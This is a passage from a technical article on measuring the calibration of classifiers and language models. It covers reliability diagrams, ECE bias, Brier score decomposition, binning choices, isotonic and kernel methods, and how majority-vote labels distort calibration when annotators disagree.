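Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained a network of this kind as a control. They trained networks to predict the label distributions of CIFAR-10H images. For the control, they first shuffled the distributions between images, so a picture of a cat might be paired with the votes for a truck. The network could learn how common each class was, but not which images belonged to it. Its accuracy was 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and its ECE was 0.029. A network trained on majority-vote labels had a worse ECE, 0.070, even though it classified 86% of the images correctly.

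This is because the control network gave almost the same probabilities for every image. Its average logarithmic penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotators' choices) was 2.297, close to the $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$ that would result from giving each of the ten classes 10% every time. The network was nearly always wrong, and its mean confidence was similarly low, at most about 0.15, since the difference between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE.

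### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score separates calibration from this kind of usefulness. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ of an event and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 or 0:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three terms in 1973, and Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove a version for binned forecasts. Let bin $k$ hold $n_k$ forecasts with mean $\bar{p}_k$ and observed frequency $\bar{y}_k$, and let $\bar{y}$ be the frequency of the event over all $n$ forecasts. If we replace each forecast with the mean of its bin, then

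$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k - \bar{p}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Within a bin, the average squared error is $\bar{y}_k(1-\bar{y}_k) + (\bar{y}_k - \bar{p}_k)^2$, the variance of the outcomes plus the squared gap. Averaging the squared gaps over the bins gives the reliability term. Averaging the variances within the bins gives the total variance of the outcomes, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, minus the resolution, which is the variance between the bins.

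Reliability is the average squared distance of the points from the diagonal, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution is their average squared distance from a horizontal line at $\bar{y}$, so it is zero when all the points lie on that line. The forecaster who always says 30% has a reliability term and a resolution of 0, so the Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A perfect forecaster also has a reliability term of 0, but the resolution equals the uncertainty, so the score is 0. High resolution alone doesn't guarantee a good score either. Prati and Johari give the example of a forecaster who states 1 whenever the event fails to happen and 0 whenever it happens. This forecaster has the highest possible resolution but a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

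For the 100 predictions, take "the prediction is correct" as the event. The overall accuracy is 0.70, so the uncertainty is 0.21. The other two terms are

$$\text{reliability} = 0.2 \times (0.05^2 + 0^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.16^2) = 0.0081$$

$$\text{resolution} = 0.2 \times (0.10^2 + 0.05^2 + 0^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.10^2) = 0.0050$$

which gives a Brier score of 0.2131. If the model had stated a confidence of 0.70 for every prediction, its score would have been 0.21. Its confidences carry some information about which predictions are correct, but the miscalibration costs more than that information is worth. With each bin's confidence corrected to its accuracy, the score would fall to 0.205.

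This top-class version is risky for comparing models, because the uncertainty term then depends on each model's accuracy. A model that is right 12% of the time and always states 0.12 scores 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106. One that is right 87% of the time and always states 0.87 scores 0.113, which is worse. *ConfidenceBench* ranks models by this version. Its baseline, which guesses among the four options with 25% confidence, scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the 15 language models scored worse than that, but this doesn't mean that guessing would have been better, since even a perfectly calibrated model with 60% accuracy and constant confidence would score 0.24. Scoring the probabilities of all the classes avoids the problem, because the outcomes are then the same for every model.

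### Which way current models err

It's no longer safe to assume that a miscalibrated image classifier is overconfident. Overconfidence looked like the typical fault of deep networks in 2017, when Guo and colleagues compared LeNet with ResNet, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still says that the remaining miscalibration is usually overconfidence. But when Hekler and colleagues tested six networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the three newest (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038).

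You can't tell from a network's type whether it will be overconfident or underconfident. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) found convolutional networks below the diagonal and transformers above it, but ConvNeXt is convolutional and underconfident. Hekler and colleagues count the older transformers among the models that tend to be overconfident.

The gap also depends on the data. When Hekler and colleagues used blurred, noisy or otherwise altered photographs, accuracy fell faster than confidence. This made the older networks more overconfident, but it moved the newer ones, which had been underconfident, down toward the diagonal, so their ECE improved even as they made more mistakes.

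Graph neural networks, which classify items connected by links, such as papers that cite one another, are often underconfident. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, attribute part of this to weight decay, a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small. If the step size is $\eta$ and the strength of the penalty in the final layer is $\lambda$, they show that the penalty acts at each step like a temperature of

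$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\eta\lambda}$$

which is slightly above 1 and so makes the probabilities more even. Weakening the penalty in the final layer alone raised confidence without the loss of accuracy that came from weakening it throughout the network.

Most evidence on language models comes from asking them to write down their confidence, which may not match the probabilities they compute internally. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The gap depended strongly on difficulty. Most of the models were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, but overconfident on logic questions from the LSAT, the law school entrance exam.

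To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models also had to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probabilities came from American life tables. For the one-year range, the average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, while on easier versions the models tended to be underconfident. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s. One explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than confidence, so confidence doesn't fall far enough on hard questions or rise far enough on easy ones. The five reasoning models did much better than the six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5% against a true probability of 54.2%, while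 the chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% against a true probability of 52.8%.

The format of a question can have a similar effect. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave GPT-4o short factual questions, and it answered 35% correctly with an ECE of 0.450. When it had four answers to choose from, its accuracy rose to 73% and its ECE fell to 0.037. *BAS* (2026) likewise reports near-zero ECE for large models on multiple-choice medical questions and severe overconfidence on harder tasks.

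Models also differ in calibration on the same questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, while Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on two of them. In the test where GPT-5.6-sol stated 98% confidence and was right 82% of the time, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried in other material.

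Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, used a much harder task. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and then give a probability for each. The model was highly overconfident, although it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it did settle. The selection probably made the overconfidence look worse, because a model that picks problems by its own estimates will pick many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

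Training methods explain some of these differences. Wang and colleagues further trained the version of their model that was underconfident on images, using four reward-based methods. Its accuracy barely changed, but the share of predictions with a confidence above 0.95 rose from 3.6% to between 69% and 93%, and the gap on text widened from −0.018 to between −0.216 and −0.248. They ran each method only once, on a small model, but the change is too large to be an accident of one run. A fifth method, which used the first half of its steps for calibration and then switched to rewards, ended with a gap of −0.095 on text and −0.019 on images.

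The original underconfidence on images may have come from training as well. The model's training target gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9 instead of 1 and divided the rest among the other options. A model that learns this target perfectly will assign about 0.9 even to answers that are always correct. A larger version of the model was overconfident on text, images and video when trained with a target of 1, and underconfident on all three when trained with the 0.9 target.

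## What binning and sample size do to the picture

Some of the gaps described above come from very small bins. In the worked example, each bin holds 20 predictions, so one more or one fewer correct prediction moves a point by 0.05. A point can be off the diagonal because the model is miscalibrated or by chance, and the choice of bins affects how much each contributes to the gap.

### Wide bins and narrow bins

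Wide bins let opposite errors cancel, as they did for Laya. Suppose the diagram for the 100 predictions had only two bins, from 0.5 to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 1. The lower bin would hold 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.65, of which 39 are correct, so its accuracy would also be 0.65. Its point would be on the diagonal, although the model was underconfident by 0.05 at one end of the bin and overconfident by 0.05 at the other. The ECE would fall from 0.072 to 0.052, and merging bins can never raise it. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) describes such cancellation as common in practice.

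Narrow bins are noisy. If a bin holds $n_m$ predictions, each with probability $p$ of being correct, the standard deviation of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}}$$

At $p = 0.8$, the standard error is 0.18 for a bin of 5 predictions, 0.09 for 20 and 0.02 for 400. With one prediction per bin, the diagram is meaningless because every point has a height of 0 or 1 whatever the model. The ECE of the 100 predictions would then be about 0.38, but even a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would average 0.33.

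The best number of bins depends on the amount of data. For $m$ equal-count bins and $n$ predictions, Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the variance of the plotted accuracies grows like $m/n$, while the squared error from averaging within bins shrinks like $1/m^2$. The total error is then roughly

$$a\,\frac{m}{n} + \frac{b}{m^2}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. This is smallest when $m$ is proportional to the cube root of $n$, so eight times as much data justifies only twice as many bins. With a fixed number of bins, the diagram generally doesn't converge to the true curve, however large the test set.

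People rarely choose the number of bins this way. Xenopoulos and colleagues note that many papers still use ten bins or fewer, as Hallenbeck did for rain in 1920. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) recommends tuning the number to each problem, but that lets authors pick a flattering diagram. The type of bin matters too. Xenopoulos and colleagues show a model that looks well calibrated with equal-count bins but miscalibrated between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width bins.

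The position of a bin edge can also matter. Suppose a model gives 100 predictions a confidence of exactly 0.8 and 80 are correct, so the ECE is 0. If the confidence of the correct ones rises to 0.801 and that of the wrong ones falls to 0.799, an edge at 0.8 puts the two groups in different bins, with accuracies of 1 and 0, and the ECE jumps to about 0.32. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) calls the ECE discontinuous because a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in the measure, as this contrived example shows.

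### Why a calibrated model gets a positive ECE

In a finite sample, a calibrated model's points scatter on both sides of the diagonal. The ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so the scatter adds up instead of canceling. For a calibrated model, the expected absolute gap in a bin is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}} \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}}$$

A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences as the worked example would have expected absolute gaps of 0.088, 0.084, 0.076, 0.062 and 0.035 in the five bins, and so an expected ECE of 0.069. The actual model's ECE of 0.072 is therefore, on its own, almost no evidence of miscalibration. The same is true of the reliability term of its Brier score, which was 0.0081, when a calibrated model would average 0.0083.

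The part of the ECE that comes from chance would halve with four times as many predictions and roughly double with four times as many bins.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted a distribution to the confidences of a 110-layer ResNet on the CIFAR-10 images and drew 200 confidences from it. They then simulated a perfectly calibrated model by making each prediction correct with probability equal to its confidence. Over a million repetitions, the ECE with 15 equal-width bins, which they call the most popular version, consistently showed a large calibration error.

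The bias is largest for models that are well calibrated. If a bin's true gap is much larger than the noise, chance raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it, so the average is roughly right. But if the true gap is zero, chance can only raise the measured gap. The ECE therefore tends to understate the improvement when recalibration turns a poorly calibrated model into a well calibrated one. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) finds the same problem in simulations and concludes that measured improvements are unreliable.

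Wide bins have the opposite effect because they hide real errors. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the ECE could be too high or too low, and the number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. Equal-count bins gave less biased results than equal-width bins.

They recommend two corrected estimators. The debiased estimator, from earlier work in meteorology, estimates how much of each bin's error is due to noise and subtracts it. Their own estimator starts with two bins containing equal numbers of examples and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models, and their own did better for miscalibrated ones.

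The choice of estimator can change which recalibration method a practitioner picks. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on ten image networks. Choosing by the usual ECE gave the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for three networks, while choosing by their own estimator did so for seven. The comparison isn't conclusive, because they estimated the true error from fitted curves.

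### Testing the 100 predictions against chance

The individual bins give better evidence than the ECE. If the model is calibrated, the number of correct predictions in a bin follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a biased coin. The table below treats every prediction in a bin as having the bin's mean confidence. The third column gives the probability that a calibrated model would have a gap at least as large as the observed one in the same direction. The last column gives the range that remains after cutting at most 5% of the distribution from each end.

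| Mean confidence | Correct of 20 | Probability if calibrated | Range of correct predictions if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 12 | 41% (12 or more) | 7 to 15 |
| 0.65 | 13 | no gap | 9 to 16 |
| 0.75 | 14 | 38% (14 or fewer) | 12 to 18 |
| 0.85 | 15 | 17% (15 or fewer) | 14 to 19 |
| 0.96 | 16 | 0.7% (16 or fewer) | 18 to 20 |

A calibrated model would show a gap at least as bad as the −0.10 at a confidence of 0.85 about one time in six. The gap of −0.16 at 0.96 is much harder to attribute to chance, partly because it is larger and partly because a calibrated model with a confidence of 0.96 is nearly always correct, which leaves little room for variation. Five bins give five chances to find a surprising gap, but the probability that a calibrated model would produce at least one gap below the diagonal as improbable as this one is still only about 4%.

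There is fairly good evidence that the model is overconfident at the top, but hardly any that it is underconfident at the bottom. The ECE doesn't show this because it averages the gap in the top bin with the gaps in four other bins, which are mostly noise.

### Consistency bands and confidence bands

Bröcker and Smith put this kind of check into the diagram itself. Their method simulates a calibrated model with the same forecasts:

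1. Keep the model's stated probabilities and bins.
2. For each prediction, draw an outcome at random, using the stated probability as the chance that it is correct.
3. Compute the accuracy of each bin from these simulated outcomes.
4. Repeat many times, and for each bin draw a bar that covers, say, the middle 90% of the simulated accuracies.

Consistency bars are drawn around the diagonal and show how far a calibrated model's points would stray from it by chance. A consistency band is the continuous version. In the worked example, the bar for the top bin runs from 0.90 to 1, and the observed point, at 0.80, is well below it. The simulation uses each prediction's own confidence, which is more accurate than using the mean for all of them.

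A confidence band instead surrounds the observed curve and shows which true accuracies are compatible with the data. For the top bin, with 16 of 20 correct, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives a 90% interval from about 0.62 to 0.91. This interval also excludes 0.96, but the true accuracy could be as low as 0.62.

The difference between a consistency bar and a confidence interval matters most when a point is inside its consistency bar. At a confidence of 0.85, the bar runs from 0.70 to 0.95, so the observed accuracy of 0.75 is consistent with calibration. But the 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.87, so a true accuracy of 0.60 also fits the data. The bin's 20 predictions are too few to tell whether the classifier is calibrated or severely overconfident at this confidence level.

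When each bin has its own 90% bar, a calibrated model with ten bins can easily have one point outside its bar. Some newer methods therefore build a single band for the whole curve. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) tests such bands on simulated data and finds that their width changes little between confidence levels of 50% and 99%, which suggests they are wider than necessary, at least in that example.

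The calibration belt, a related tool from medical statistics, is a confidence band around a fitted polynomial. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) draws one belt for a model on its development sample and another on an outside sample. The belt contains the whole diagonal on the development sample, but on the outside sample the 95% belt is entirely below the diagonal for probabilities above 0.42, so the model overstates those risks.

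No real model is perfectly calibrated, so with enough data a test of perfect calibration will reject almost any model, even one whose errors are too small to matter. *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets* (2026) therefore offers a Bayesian test of whether the curve lies within a chosen region, in addition to one for perfect calibration. The tests are meant for models that output ranges or sets instead of full probabilities. In its simulations, 20 cases were enough to detect large errors.

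Most of these methods assume that the predictions are independent. Weather forecasts often aren't, because one storm affects neighboring places and consecutive days. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) evaluates thunderstorm forecasts on a map grid over the seas north of Australia, and computes confidence intervals by resampling whole blocks of neighboring cells and days. Resampling single cells would have treated one storm as many independent observations and made the intervals too narrow. Test sets for language models can have the same problem when they contain several questions about one passage.

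### Nine, ten and eleven bins in Niamey

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, show with real data how much the number of bins can matter. They used next-day forecasts of the probability of rain in Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, with 92 forecasts for each method (86 in the preprint). One method, called EMOS, statistically corrects the output of a group of weather simulations. They drew its diagram with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different curves. The ten-bin curve has a sharp upward spike at a forecast of about 0.25, which they attribute to a bin with few forecasts.

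With roughly 90 forecasts and ten bins, an average bin holds nine, so its point would move by 0.11 if one more of those days had been rainy. Changing the number of bins moves all the interior edges, and the curve's shape can change substantially even if only a few days switch bins.

Equal-count bins don't fully solve this. Forecasts often repeat the same value, and when identical forecasts fall at a bin edge, the method has to put them all on one side or split them arbitrarily. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that the results can be unstable even for large data sets. Loveday and colleagues agree that the choice of bins can distort measures of calibration, but note that the effect is smaller with more data.

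### Isotonic regression

To replace hand-picked bins, Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression, which finds the never-falling curve that best fits the outcomes. Its bins come from the data, so two people with the same forecasts and outcomes will always get the same diagram. The procedure is called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

1. Sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and start with each distinct forecast value in its own block. The block's value is the share of its outcomes in which the event happened.
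2. If a block has a higher value than the next one, merge the two and give the merged block the average of all its outcomes.
3. Repeat until the values never fall from left to right.

Take six forecasts:

| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After merging 0.3 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After merging 0.6 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

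The outcomes fall from 1 to 0 between the forecasts of 0.3 and 0.4, so the algorithm merges those two. It does the same for 0.6 and 0.8. The values then no longer fall anywhere, so the algorithm stops. The diagram plots the last row against the forecasts, which gives a horizontal stretch at 0.5 from 0.3 to 0.8. That stretch acts as a bin with four forecasts and two events.

In Niamey, this method gave a clear picture of the main ensemble forecast, which counts how many of 52 weather simulations predict rain. When 9 to 20 of them (17% to 38%) predicted rain, it rained on 12.5% of days. When 21 to 42 (40% to 81%) did, it rained on 48.1% of days. Within that second range, a higher forecast was no evidence of a higher chance of rain. The ensemble's Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from forecasting the overall frequency of rain every day.

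The method also measures miscalibration as the amount by which the Brier score falls when the isotonic values replace the forecasts. For the six forecasts, the score falls from 0.245 to 0.167. Prati and Johari note that the method can also split the Brier score without choosing bins. But like the ECE, the measure can't be negative, so chance pushes it above zero even for calibrated models.

Small samples remain a problem. In the example, the values of 0 and 1 at the two ends each come from a single forecast. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add consistency or confidence bands by resampling. They simulate outcomes from the original forecasts for a consistency band and from the isotonic values for a confidence band. In simulations, their 90% bands contained the true curve about 90% of the time or slightly more. When forecasts can take any value, the estimate's error shrinks like the cube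 root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as much data, instead of the four times needed when there are only a few distinct forecast values.

The method assumes that the true curve never falls, so a higher forecast never means a lower chance of the event. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this assumption natural because practitioners usually dismiss falling stretches as noise. Roelofs and colleagues, whose estimator makes the same assumption, argue that standard training should produce rising curves. In simulations with rising curves, the isotonic diagram had smaller errors than every binning method tested, with one exception. When the true curve was almost flat, binning with very few bins did slightly better.

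But the argument from training doesn't cover confidence that a language model states in words, and some frontier models have stated higher confidence for wrong answers than for correct ones. Isotonic regression can't show such a pattern. If the outcomes for forecasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 were 1, 1, 0 and 0, it would fit a flat line at 0.5. A long flat stretch can therefore mean that the forecasts carry no information or that they are misleading.

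A practical advantage is that several curves can be drawn in one diagram without any dispute over how to choose the bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues later compared solar flare forecasts from different institutions this way and found that two, one from a Belgian observatory and one from Trinity College Dublin, overstated the chance of a flare.

### Kernel smoothing

The other main replacement gives up bins altogether. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, estimate the curve at each forecast value $t$ by a weighted average of all the outcomes, in which forecasts near $t$ count most:

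$$\hat{\mu}(t) = \frac{\sum_i K_\sigma(t, f_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K_\sigma(t, f_i)}$$

Here $f_i$ is a forecast, $y_i$ is its outcome, and the kernel $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve whose width, the bandwidth $\sigma$, controls the smoothing. For the six forecasts above, with a bandwidth of 0.1, the estimate at 0.5 is about 0.55. It gives relative weights of 0.61 each to the forecasts at 0.4 and 0.6, 0.14 to the one at 0.3 and almost nothing to the others. Near 0 and 1, part of the bell curve would extend beyond the possible range, so the method folds that part back inside.

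The bandwidth could be as arbitrary as the number of bins, so Błasiok and Nakkiran choose it by a rule. They smooth the differences between outcomes and forecasts and take the average size of the result as the error. More smoothing makes this error smaller, so there is exactly one bandwidth at which the error equals the bandwidth. They use this bandwidth to draw the diagram and report the same value as the calibration error, called SmoothECE. In one of their examples, the ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and the SmoothECE is 0.138, with an uncertainty of 0.016.

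SmoothECE doesn't jump when forecasts move slightly, and it is tied to a clear quantity: how far one would have to move the forecasts, on average, to make the model calibrated. If that distance is $d$, then for the whole population

$$\tfrac{1}{2}d \le \text{SmoothECE} \le 2\sqrt{d}$$

The ordinary binned ECE gives a weaker guarantee. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) shows that the distance from calibration, $d$, is at most the binned ECE plus the average bin width. With ten bins, the average width is 0.1, so an ECE of 0.03 guarantees only that $d$ is at most 0.13.

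Unlike isotonic regression, kernel smoothing can show a curve that falls, and Błasiok and Nakkiran include a simulated example. They acknowledge that kernel smoothing is less suitable when forecasters state only round numbers, because each value can then have its own bin. The curve can also mislead where there are few forecasts, because it depends on the outcomes of forecasts farther away. Their software makes the line thinner there.

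Kernel diagrams have begun to appear in work on language models, sometimes without the automatic bandwidth. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes the bandwidth at 0.05 for every diagram, which makes the diagrams easier to compare but brings back a choice that can affect their shape. The paper also plots separate histograms of confidence for correct and incorrect answers, so readers can see how many of each lie behind each part of the curve.

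### What to ask of a published diagram

The number of predictions in each bin is the most useful thing to look for. At a confidence of 0.85, it takes about 200 predictions for a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy to equal two standard deviations, and about 1,300 for a gap of 0.02. Some authors leave out the smallest bins, which helps only a little. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence in language models, omits bins with fewer than 10 samples, but at an accuracy of 0.8, the measured accuracy of a bin of 10 still has a standard deviation of 0.13. Authors who omit bins should say whether their ECE includes them.

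A diagram should have consistency or confidence bands, and the caption should specify which they are and whether the method treats the predictions as independent. Researchers who use bins should state the number and type, and show that the main conclusion holds under a different choice. Plotting an isotonic or kernel curve beside the binned one is an easy way to check this.

An ECE is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the value that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences and bins would get by chance. The simulation used to draw consistency bands also gives this baseline with almost no extra computation. An ECE of 0.07 could indicate serious miscalibration on a test set of 50,000 items but could be due to chance alone on a test set of 100.

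A reliability diagram should also come with a description of where the labels came from, because more data will narrow the uncertainty bands but can't remove a gap that the labels cause.

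## Why majority-vote accuracy can make a calibrated model look underconfident

Suppose 60% of annotators find a request polite and 40% find it neutral. One model gives "polite" a probability of 0.6, and another gives it a probability of 1. Both predict the majority class, so both count as correct. Over many requests like this one, the first model would have an ECE of 0.4, and the second would have an ECE of 0. The first model's point in the reliability diagram would be at (0.6, 1), far above the diagonal, although 0.6 is exactly the share of annotators who find the request polite.

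Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, use a 60–40 split to argue that judging models only by their accuracy on majority labels penalizes honest uncertainty. But confidence doesn't affect accuracy, which depends only on the class the model ranks first. The penalty appears when confidence is compared with that accuracy, as in the diagram and the ECE.

### The oracle classifier

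Baan and colleagues turn this into a general argument. They start from a requirement that seems hard to reject: a classifier that outputs the label distribution of every item should count as perfectly calibrated. They imagine such a classifier, the oracle, and grade it against majority votes:

1. On each item, the oracle predicts the class with the largest share of the votes.
2. The majority-vote label is the same class, so the oracle's accuracy is 1 in every bin.
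3. The oracle's confidence is the largest share, which is below 1 wherever people disagree.
4. Accuracy is therefore higher than mean confidence in every bin that contains a disputed item.

No bin has a negative gap, so with any choice of bins, the oracle's ECE is 1 minus the average largest share. The oracle looks more underconfident when people disagree more.

Baan and colleagues point out that per-class and full-vector calibration have the same problem. A per-class diagram for "entailment" shows how often entailment is the majority-vote label. It always is when 80% of annotators choose it and never is when 20% do, so the oracle's points at 0.8 and 0.2 have heights of 1 and 0. This is an extreme version of the S-shape that underconfident models produce.

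The argument is sound, but it applies to majority-vote labels, not to reliability diagrams in general. If we grade the oracle against one randomly chosen annotator per item, its predictions made with 0.6 confidence are correct 60% of the time, and all its points fall on the diagonal. The paper's title, *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, is therefore broader than its proof. Tao and colleagues accept the criticism but still use ECE, computing it against labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes.

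The oracle's 0.6 is too low as a forecast of how a large vote will turn out, because the class with 60% support will almost always win. The diagram is correct in that sense, but the gap is not evidence that the model understates how many people agree with its prediction.

### The result on ChaosNLI

Baan and colleagues tested the argument on ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes on each of 4,645 items, so the standard error of each label's vote share is at most 0.05. Nie and colleagues built the dataset from 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items and 1,532 items from a task in which annotators read the beginning and end of a story and choose which of two events better explains what happened in between.

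Baan and colleagues used the 1,514 SNLI items. To have a real model to compare with the oracle, they trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on SNLI's training data three times and averaged the results:

| | RoBERTa | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority vote | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Per-class ECE | 0.10 | 0.16 |

RoBERTa's probabilities were far from the annotators' votes, even though by either ECE it looks better calibrated than a classifier that reproduces those votes exactly. The total variation distance between its probabilities and the votes (half the sum of the absolute differences) averaged 0.26, so RoBERTa would have had to move about a quarter of its probability to other classes to match the annotators.

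The two ECEs also come from opposite errors, which the figures don't show because they are unsigned. The oracle's accuracy is 1, so an ECE of 0.25 means its average confidence is 0.75, which makes it look underconfident. RoBERTa was mostly overconfident, and Baan and colleagues got its lowest ECE, 0.03, by dividing its raw scores by 2, which lowers confidence.

The oracle's ECE would be lower on ordinary inference data, because Nie and colleagues picked items on which the original annotators had disagreed. In a pilot, they collected 50 new votes for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The entropy of the votes on each item, a measure of spread that is 0 when everyone agrees, averaged 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI.

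The oracle's accuracy is also inflated, because Baan and colleagues built it from the same 100 votes that determine the majority label. Its top class therefore always matches that label. A model that predicted the label distribution of the whole population would sometimes give the highest probability to a class that narrowly lost among these 100 people, so its accuracy would be below 1 and its ECE somewhat smaller than the oracle's.

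### More votes make the gap larger

How much smaller depends on the number of votes behind each label. Take an item with two classes, and let $p$ be the share of the population that would choose the more popular one. The model knows $p$, predicts the more popular class and states a confidence of $p$. The label comes from $m$ independent votes, where $m$ is odd so that there can be no tie. The prediction is correct if more than half of the votes go to the predicted class, which has the probability

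$$A_m(p) = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{m-k}$$

With one vote, this is just $p$. With three votes, either all three or exactly two must go to the predicted class, so for $p = 0.7$

$$A_3(0.7) = 0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

When a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.7, that is the probability that one annotator will agree with it, while its majority-vote accuracy is the probability that most of a panel will. With five independent votes, this accuracy is 0.837, and it tends to 1 as the number of votes grows. The same calculation underlies Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which says that a large jury is more reliable than its individual members if each is right more often than not.

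Now suppose that a model matches the label distribution on 100 items. On 40 of them the more popular class has a share of 0.95, on 30 it has 0.70 and on 30 it has 0.55. This table gives the expected accuracy in each group:

| Items | Share and confidence | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 101 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 1.000 | 1 |
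| 30 | 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.593 | 0.844 | 1 |
| **ECE** | | **0** | **0.050** | **0.074** | **0.198** | **0.245** |

For five votes, the ECE is

$$0.4 \times 0.049 + 0.3 \times 0.137 + 0.3 \times 0.043 \approx 0.074$$

The model and the people's opinions are the same in every column, and only the number of voters per item changes. Adding annotators makes the majority label more stable, but it also makes a calibrated model look less calibrated. These figures ignore sampling noise, which would increase all of them.

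The number of votes also changes the shape of the curve. With five votes, the gap is zero at a share of 0.5, rises to a maximum of about 0.15 near a share of 0.76 and falls back to zero at 1. With unlimited votes, the curve is a flat line at a height of 1, so the gap is $1-p$ and is largest for items that are almost evenly split. One model can therefore produce quite different diagrams on two test sets that have the same amount of disagreement but different numbers of votes per item.

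Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) found in *SCRUPLES* that deciding labels by a small vote limits the score any model can reach. They collected judgments about everyday moral conflicts, including 10,000 pairs of actions for which five annotators chose the less ethical one. To find the limit, they imagined an oracle that knows the label distributions but not the votes, and estimated that its F1 score on the pairs would be about 0.85. This F1 score averages performance over the two options and should be close to accuracy. The oracle would therefore miss roughly one label in seven, because five people often fail to choose the option that most people would.

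The calculation for the 100 items assumes that every item in a group has the same label distribution, but a bin can also have a soft average of 0.70 when annotators agree on every item. Suppose a model gives 100 items a confidence of 0.70. All annotators choose the predicted class on 70 of them and a different class on the other 30. Accuracy is then 0.70 with any number of votes, and there is no gap, because voting creates one only where annotators disagree about an item. Lourie and colleagues note that an ordinary classifier's output can't distinguish these two cases. A probability of 0.5 may reflect uncertainty about which label people agree on, or a confident prediction that they are evenly divided.

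### Splitting the gap in two

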